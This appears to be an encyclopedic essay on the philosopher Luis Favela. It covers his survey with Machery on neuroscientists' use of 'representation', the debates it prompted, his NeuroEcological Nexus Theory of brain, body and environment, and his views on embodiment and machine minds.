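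Favela shares Inês Hipólito's opposition to cognitivism, but in *Reply to Inês Hipólito*, he and Machery asked how radical her proposal could be if she meant to keep the concept of representation. They added that their findings would support leaving cognitivism only if sharing a vague word across disciplines had been of little scientific value.

### From "untenable" to useful

That last condition reflects a change in what they wanted to do about the concept. *The Untenable Status Quo* (Favela and Machery 2022), the preprint of the study, argued that the concept was unclear and confused and that scientists should reform or eliminate it. The published version, based on the same 736 responses, has a neutral title and more cautious wording. Researchers could reform the concept by specifying what makes something a representation and how it differs from a natural sign, or they could eliminate it,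 as chemists eliminated phlogiston, the substance that burning things were once thought to release. Favela and Machery expected most scientists to prefer reform but took no side themselves.

By January 2024 they thought both remedies unlikely to succeed, because scientists paid little attention to philosophers' work on representation and eliminating the concept would require an alternative that was just as widely acceptable. They therefore proposed a third option, which the historian of science Hans-Jörg Rheinberger calls an "epistemology of the imprecise". Biologists have never agreed on exactly what a gene is, and because the word is loose, molecular and behavioural biologists can use it to talk to each other. Researchers in the sciences of the mind might be able to use "representation" in the same way.

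This option was little more than an afterthought in 2023, but it became central to *The concept of representation in the brain sciences*, their 2025 article in *Mind & Language*. The survey gives it little support, and Machery himself has called the proposal a gambit. The survey measured how unsure people were, not whether their uncertainty had helped or hindered research. Showing that would require tracing how the word helped ideas spread between fields and comparing the benefits with the errors it caused.

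Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, defend imprecision on different grounds. They argue that scientists have to tolerate it, useful or not, because nobody yet knows what a successful explanation of memory or decision-making will look like. Neurons in the retina, for example, respond to pressure on the eyeball as well as to light, which is why people see spots when they press their eyes. Scientists say that these neurons represent only light, because light is what matters for explaining vision. For most of the brain, they don't yet know which properties matter, and philosophers can't find out by analysing the concept. This argument counts against defining the term prematurely, but it doesn't help a researcher decide whether two colleagues mean the same thing by it.

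### The 2025 panel

Three critics published commentaries on the *Mind & Language* article: Rosa Cao, a Stanford philosopher who trained as a neuroscientist; Frances Egan, a philosopher at Rutgers; and John Krakauer, a neurologist and neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins. Middlebrooks (2025) brought them together with Favela and Machery that June for his podcast episode *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*

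Cao objected that neuroscience has many subcultures, each of which can use "representation" confidently in its own way, and that the survey may not have captured those uses. In computer science, any state that carries information about an input is a representation, while in systems neuroscience the word often means the current pattern of activity. She sees nothing wrong with this as long as nobody shifts from one meaning to another and presents the result as an explanation of thought. The ratings did not split into clear agreement and clear disagreement, as one might expect if her account is right, but researchers who are confident about their own work could easily hesitate over a short scenario about someone else's.

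Machery answered that even an almost empty use of the word steers scientists towards some models of the brain and away from others, such as the dynamical models that Favela favours.

Egan denied that neuroscientists are confused. She thinks they mean something causal or informational, and that they talk of representation for practical reasons. When a frog catches a fly, its brain goes through a long chain of events, and saying one state represents the fly picks out the part that matters for explaining the catch. It also lets scientists describe the outcome as getting something right or wrong, which connects the causal story with the ability they set out to explain. Physiologists don't say that stomachs represent, because nobody needs to make sense of digestion in this way. In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, Orlandi (2026) describes Egan's position as an alternative to both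 realism and fictionalism, the view that such talk is a useful fiction.

Machery replied that if "represents" just meant "responds to", participants would have rated the two alike. Instead, in the survey's best-supported result, they were happy with "responds to" and ambivalent about "represents". Krakauer thought this gave scientists too much credit. In his experience, they use the words interchangeably at work and notice a difference only when surveyed. This objection challenges the survey's method, since elicitation is supposed to reveal ordinary usage. Krakauer added that researchers rarely say "represents" of a reflex in the spinal cord but readily say it of the same kind of correlation in the prefrontal cortex, because the task there is more cognitive. Machery pointed out that analysing published texts could test this without prompting anyone.

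Krakauer disliked the proposal to encourage imprecision more than anyone. In the abstract of his commentary, *Where did real representations go*, he calls it "a sad fate" for a deep and important concept. He told the panel that a week on a neurology ward would convince anyone that mental representations are real, because disease and injury can take away a person's ability to imagine a shape and manipulate it while leaving language intact. He complains that neuroscientists also apply the word "representation" to mere correlations, which makes them seem closer to explaining this ability than they are. He expects evidence about neurons to help scientists choose between psychological theories, but he thinks the explanations will stay in psychological terms.

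Favela answered that this leaves neuroscientists with very little to do. Krakauer replied that nobody criticises researchers who study reflexes for leaving out particle physics. Krakauer met more objections when he said that a memory is not a representation until someone recalls it, just as there is no Word document in a computer until someone opens it. Cao insisted that the document is there before anyone opens it. Machery said that a map of Paris buried in his garden would still be a map of Paris even if nobody ever looked at it again.

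Favela and Machery ended up disagreeing about the remedy. Machery had once thought that philosophers should clarify scientific concepts, but he had found few lasting successes, because users soon ignore or alter a proposed definition. Cao mentioned temperature, a concept that scientists eventually made precise themselves, and Machery noted that this took them hundreds of years. He now thinks that loose concepts help science by letting ideas move between fields. Favela preferred to "go scorched earth" and get rid of representations. He praised Cao's list of the word's different meanings but asked why people don't just name the specific thing they mean instead of saying "representation".

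In *Use and usability*, Ben Baker, Cao, Richmond and colleagues distinguish representations that merely carry information from those in a form the system could use and those it actually uses. They offer no single definition and say that even they might not agree on one. Their scheme could be read as a reform of the term "representation", or as a list of the more exact terms that Favela wants people to use instead.

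Much everyday neuroscience would lose little by following his suggestion, since the people he surveyed already accept "responds to" and "carries information about". The suggestion is harder to follow in a case that Krakauer raised, in which the architect Antoni Gaudí pictured his design for the Sagrada Família before builders started on it. The building did not yet exist for his brain to respond to, so someone who gives up the word "representation" still has to explain how his thoughts could be about it.

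## The Ecological Brain and Favela's remarks on AI

In *The Ecological Brain* (2024), Favela tries to combine neuroscience's account of neurons with ecological psychology's account of behaviour. He titled the first chapter "Making everybody upset". The two fields disagree about what they should be explaining. If an orangutan reaches for an apple, a neuroscientist might look for cells whose activity tracks the fruit or the arm, while an ecological psychologist would study how the ape moves in relation to the tree. They also disagree about whether representations explain any of this.

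The 2016 commentary *Perception and Reality* accepts the criticism that ecological psychology lacks ties to the structure and function of animals' visual systems. It points to the neuroscientist Paul Cisek, who was inspired by Gibson and studies how brains choose between competing affordances, or opportunities for action. But Favela told Brain Inspired in July 2024 that he does not count Cisek's account as ecological psychology because it relies on neural computation and representation.

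Favela's own solution, the NeuroEcological Nexus Theory (NExT), keeps the core principles of ecological psychology, including direct perception, and adds an account of the brain. Paul Middlebrooks, the neuroscientist who hosts the podcast, described this as a compromise in which ecological psychologists give up Gibson's idea of resonance. Neuroscientists would give up more, though, because they would have to abandon representations, which many of them use to explain almost everything.

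Favela deliberately left "mind" undefined in the book so that readers would not argue about their favourite definitions. He means something close to William James's idea of mindedness, which is acting intelligently and with goals, as animals do when they feed or flee.

### The six hypotheses

Favela's first hypothesis is that the organism-environment system is the privileged scale for understanding the mind. Scientists can still study a brain separately to keep their work manageable, but they should remember that it is always in a body and that the body is always in an environment. This goes further than his earlier view that researchers may draw the borders of cognition wherever it suits their question. Middlebrooks asked what the hypothesis means for the individual person, and Favela said he could not solve that problem.

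The second hypothesis is that populations of neurons generate the brain states that matter. Favela thinks a single neuron is too small to deal with something as complicated as a face, and a whole brain region is probably too big. He admits that "population" is hard to define and that the right size may depend on the task. His main influence here is Gerald Edelman, who proposed that brains develop by a kind of natural selection that strengthens connections that help the animal and weakens others.

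The third is that mind is based on low-dimensional neural dynamics. If a researcher records 100 neurons, their activity at any moment is a list of 100 numbers, or a point in a space with 100 dimensions. But neurons in a population often rise and fall together. In a simple case, the whole list r(t) is close to

r(t) ≈ r̄ + x(t) · p + y(t) · q

where r̄ is the neurons' average activity, p and q are fixed patterns across all 100 of them, and x and y give the strength of each pattern at time t. Two numbers now do the work of 100, and the activity moves around on a flat plane inside the larger space. Such a surface is called a manifold, and it can also be curved. For cells that track which way an animal is facing, the manifold is a ring, because a full turn brings the activity back to where it started.

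Favela's example in the book is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The best-known neural torus comes from grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal crosses a floor. If the animal walks far enough in either of two directions, the cells return to the same pattern of activity, so the manifold loops back on itself in both directions. Favela finds it "mind boggling" that the point on the torus moves in real time as the animal moves.

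The fourth hypothesis applies the same idea to the body. A synergy is a group of parts that organize themselves into a unit to carry out a task. An arm can move in many ways, but when someone reaches for a cup, the joints and muscles work together, which rules out most of those movements.

According to the fifth hypothesis, mind emerges from the low-dimensional activity of the whole system. Favela thinks intelligence comes from coordination between the brain's manifolds, the body's synergies and a few features of the environment, none of which would be enough alone.

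The last hypothesis is that a finite set of universal principles explains the architecture of the mind. Favela compares this to the lungs. Genes do not need to specify the position of every airway if they can specify a rule such as "split every now and then". Splitting in two about 23 times would produce more than eight million branches. He hopes that a few principles of this kind, such as similar structure at different scales, will replace one-off explanations of particular abilities.

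### Walking through a gap

Favela illustrates the theory with an animal approaching an opening. William Warren, who later endorsed Favela's book, and Suzanne Whang studied the human case in 1987. They found that people of different sizes start turning their shoulders when the ratio of the gap's width to their shoulder width falls below about 1.3.

A walker can get something close to this ratio from the light, without knowing how far away the gap is. For someone walking straight towards it,

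A / E = 2 tan(α/2) / tan γ

where A is the width of the gap, E is the walker's eye height, α is the horizontal angle between its two sides, and γ is the angle from the horizon down to its base. Suppose the eyes are 1.6 metres up and the gap is 0.8 metres wide. From four metres away, tan(α/2) is 0.1 and tan γ is 0.4. From two metres both have doubled, and the answer is still 0.5. An adult's eye height and shoulder width hardly change, so this number is enough to tell whether the gap is passable. New Books Network's *Luis H. H. Favela, "The Ecological Brain"* describes Favela as treating affordances as a kind of dimensional reduction, which fits this example well.

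In the body, walking is a synergy. The angles of the thigh, shin and foot change together so closely that they trace a loop near a flat plane, and two numbers can therefore describe most of their movement. In the brain, the activity of a population of neurons moves along its manifold as the walker approaches. In *A NeuroEcological Theory of Organism-Environment Cognitive Systems*, a talk for the University of Sussex in November 2025, Favela proposed that the affordance emerges when all three are coordinated.

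The hard part is the coordination between brain, body and environment. When Middlebrooks saw the book's diagram of the three sets of manifolds and their connections, he thought an enormous amount remained to be done, and Favela agreed. The brain, body and environment would also change together if the brain were building a model of the gap and sending commands to the legs.

Other ecological neuroscientists might object to the three-way division itself. *Affordance switching in self-organizing brain-body-environment systems* (2023) argues that a synergy can span brain, body and environment, as in skilled tool use, which makes the boundaries between them partly artificial. Favela says much the same about divisions in nature, but his diagram keeps the boundaries.

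### What would count against it

Favela has said it would hurt his theory if the torus turned out to be a "one shot deal" that applied only to an animal's movement in space, because it would then not be a universal principle. Middlebrooks reassured him that researchers have found many manifolds in many tasks. But if every task has its own kind of manifold, that is also a problem for someone looking for a small set of principles.

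In the Sussex talk, Favela makes the more testable claim that neural population dynamics map regularly onto particular affordance events. He bases it on recent evidence that the dynamics are similar in different animals performing similar actions. An experimenter could test the claim by having people wear a bulky frame that makes their shoulders too wide for a gap they could previously walk through. It would support Favela if some of their brain activity changed with the ratio of gap width to body width. It would count against him if researchers found only activity that followed the gap's width in centimetres, or leg movements regardless of the gap.

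Some existing evidence about dimensions is awkward for Favela's view. In 2019, Carsen Stringer and colleagues reported that when mice saw thousands of natural images, activity in their visual cortex spread over a very large number of dimensions. Favela could reply that a mouse looking at pictures is not perceiving an affordance, but that reply raises the possibility that neural activity looks low-dimensional in many experiments because the animals are doing something simple.

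The torus is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the organism-environment system is always the privileged scale. Edvard and May-Britt Moser's group in Norway found that grid cells in rats keep the same arrangement on the torus during sleep, when the animals are not moving through any environment. The brain's wiring therefore seems to maintain the structure. A defender of NExT could say that the wiring developed through movement in an environment, but that claim is about the wiring's origin rather than what maintains the torus during sleep.

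Middlebrooks also asked whether a manifold in the brain was too much like a representation for an ecological psychologist. Favela said it was fine as a redescription of brain activity that is causally connected to the affordance. He objects only to the idea that the manifold gives the action its meaning. In his view a cup is meaningful because someone can drink from it. He thinks cognitivists who put the meaning in the brain have not explained where it came from, as with Marr's rules. But the recordings don't support his view over the cognitivist one, because if researchers can read an animal's position from its neural activity, a cognitivist will call that activity a map.

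The book seems to have had few if any scholarly reviews. The hardest question in the interview was about planning. Favela had argued that the meaning of Middlebrooks's favourite drink shows in the drinking. But Middlebrooks also has to plan to buy the drink before it runs out, and this planning seems to happen inside his head. Favela conceded that it was fair to push the question back a step, and that critics keep doing this to ecological psychologists. *The Ecological Brain* promises to explain "other forms of intelligent behavior and thought" as well as perception and action, so planning is a gap in what the theory set out to explain.

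### The dispute over resonance

Favela dismisses resonance as a metaphor that Gibson used because the science of the time offered nothing better. Vicente Raja, a friend of Favela's since Cincinnati, defends the idea in Brain Inspired's *BI 223 Vicente Raja* (2025). He defines resonance as a process in which the same ecological information constrains both an organism's interactions with its environment and its brain activity. Raja thinks the term is less spooky than it sounds, because Gibson took it from the neurophysiologist Karl Lashley. Lashley had removed larger and larger pieces of animals' brains without finding where a memory was stored, and he concluded that the information somehow resonated through the whole brain. Gibson used the word often in his 1966 book on the senses.

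Raja's way to test it is to pick an ecological variable known to guide some behaviour, record people's brain activity with a mobile EEG while they move around, and look for the same variable in the signal. For a ball coming towards someone, the variable could be the size of its image divided by the rate at which the image grows, which is roughly the time left before the ball arrives.

Middlebrooks objected that researchers can find a correlate of almost anything they look for. Raja replied that this applies equally to people who look for computations. That is true, but the objection still means that finding the variable would not be enough, since a neuroscientist who believes in representations would also expect the brain to track the time before a collision.

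*Between Ecological Psychology and Enactivism* (2020) explains why Raja studies how the central nervous system resonates with the organized activity of the whole agent. Looking for resonance only between brain regions would leave out environmental variables, and looking for it directly between the brain and the environment would leave out what the rest of the body does.

This is close to what Favela wants. *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* (2018) suggests that neural dynamics could explain how resonance works, and NExT might be read as an attempt to do that under another name. Raja himself has said that the brain's part in perceiving an affordance could be a manifold of the kind Favela describes. Favela is right that the word "resonance" explains little without a mechanism, but with Raja's version an experimenter at least knows what to look for.

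### Borrowed concepts

The two friends disagree more about how to deal with neuroscientists. In February 2026 they joined Matthieu de Wit on Brain Inspired to discuss the Simons Collaboration on Ecological Neuroscience, whose plan to study how brains "encode affordances" had annoyed Favela. Middlebrooks had hoped for a debate with the project's supporters, but this did not work out, so only critics took part. The project had not yet published any results.

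Raja was the most relaxed, and didn't much mind if neuroscientists called their results encoding, as long as they let animals move around and measured the information available to them. He would look first at how they defined and measured an affordance, and at whether they had read the experiments of the last 40 years. De Wit hoped for open data that ecological psychologists could analyse themselves. Favela asked why the project had to use "ecological" and "affordances" when English has so many other words. He said he wants to win some fights because he wants to be on the side of reality.

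He gave the example of Dutch towns designed with reminders for people with dementia, who he says can live fairly healthy lives there. Middlebrooks answered that a neuroscientist could say the reminders help the working parts of the brain do their job. De Wit calls this kind of answer an escape hatch. In his laboratory, restricting people's hands affected their ability to mentally rotate objects, though the task did not require hands. A neuroscientist can always say that the restriction changed the brain and the brain did the thinking.

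De Wit thinks this is an error, but his experiment shows only that hands influence mental rotation, which both sides can accept. His practical point is stronger, since someone who thinks of dementia only as a brain disorder may be less likely to try redesigning a town.

Middlebrooks thought it was up to ecological psychologists to show that their approach explains more. Favela disagreed, because he thinks neuroscientists have not worked out their own theoretical commitments and dismiss ecological psychology partly because they far outnumber ecological psychologists. He was more hopeful about technology, because researchers can now record brains, bodies and surroundings together, which was hardly possible in Gibson's time.

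All three guests acknowledged limits to ecological psychology. Raja joked that three days a week he thinks it is only a theory of perception, and on the other two he hopes for something broader. De Wit said that the field's concepts for brain activity are still too general. A cognitivist can explain why damage to a particular area disrupts speech by identifying the computations that took place there, but De Wit has no equally specific account. Favela expressed a more modest hope than in his book, saying that a future theory of imagination will probably be consistent with ecological psychology without being part of it.

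### Remarks on artificial intelligence

Favela began his comments on AI in the July 2024 interview with robots. In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks was working with robots that were terrible at recognizing shapes and getting around, and decided to let them use the world as "its own best model" instead of having them build an internal one. Favela considers this a Gibsonian lesson, although he says Brooks would connect it to research on embodiment. Favela saw little sign of the same influence on the AI of 2024 and thought companies such as OpenAI did not really care about bodies.

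When Middlebrooks asked what NExT could do for AI, Favela said, "I would be okay if it never influences AI research." But he suggested that engineers might build robots with brain-like networks that use information from the environment and collapse their many possible movements into synergies. He likes the machines that Edelman called brain-based devices. According to Favela, a team of these devices played soccer against robots with ready-made symbolic rules, lost badly at first, and began to win once they had learned.

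He also distinguished building useful tools from explaining how people work. He called systems that answer in ordinary language "cool" and "awesome", but doubted that we can learn much about ourselves from them. He could not see neural networks as intelligent in the way humans are, because "they don't have a world". He was using "world" in the sense of philosophers such as Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, for whom people live in a world they care about. An animal cares about its hunger and where its limbs are, and Favela thinks this concern comes from a very long evolutionary history.

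Middlebrooks asked whether a robot that continuously perceived and acted would have a world. Favela said, "I don't know. Maybe." He was sceptical that it would have a mind like ours and thought it would have to care, but he did not want to rule out artificial minds in principle.

Part of this has dated, because by late 2026 developers have connected general-purpose AI models to robots, so an advanced AI system may now have a body and surroundings to act in. Favela's point about caring is harder to check, because a robot could do a job perfectly without anything mattering to it. His theory, NExT, does not settle whether a robot could have a mind either. He describes complexity science as neutral about what a system is made of, so someone could use NExT to argue that a suitable robot would have one. His doubts come from phenomenology and evolution rather than from NExT.

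In February 2026 Favela criticized a commentary in *Nature* that, by his account, argued that artificial general intelligence had already arrived. The commentary answered the objection that intelligence needs a body by pointing to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed. Favela replied that Hawking "wasn't born in a wheelchair" and had spent years walking around like anyone else.

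Favela is right that Hawking is a poor example of a mind without a body. But this leaves open whether a machine could become intelligent in some other way. As of late 2026, AI systems without bodies do a great deal of difficult intellectual work. Favela's claim is no longer plausible if he means that such work requires a body, but these systems' performance does not refute it if he means that they lack minds like ours.

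Favela does not appear to have taken a public position on AI risk, alignment or governance. His doubts about machine minds do not imply one, because a system that cares about nothing could still do harm.
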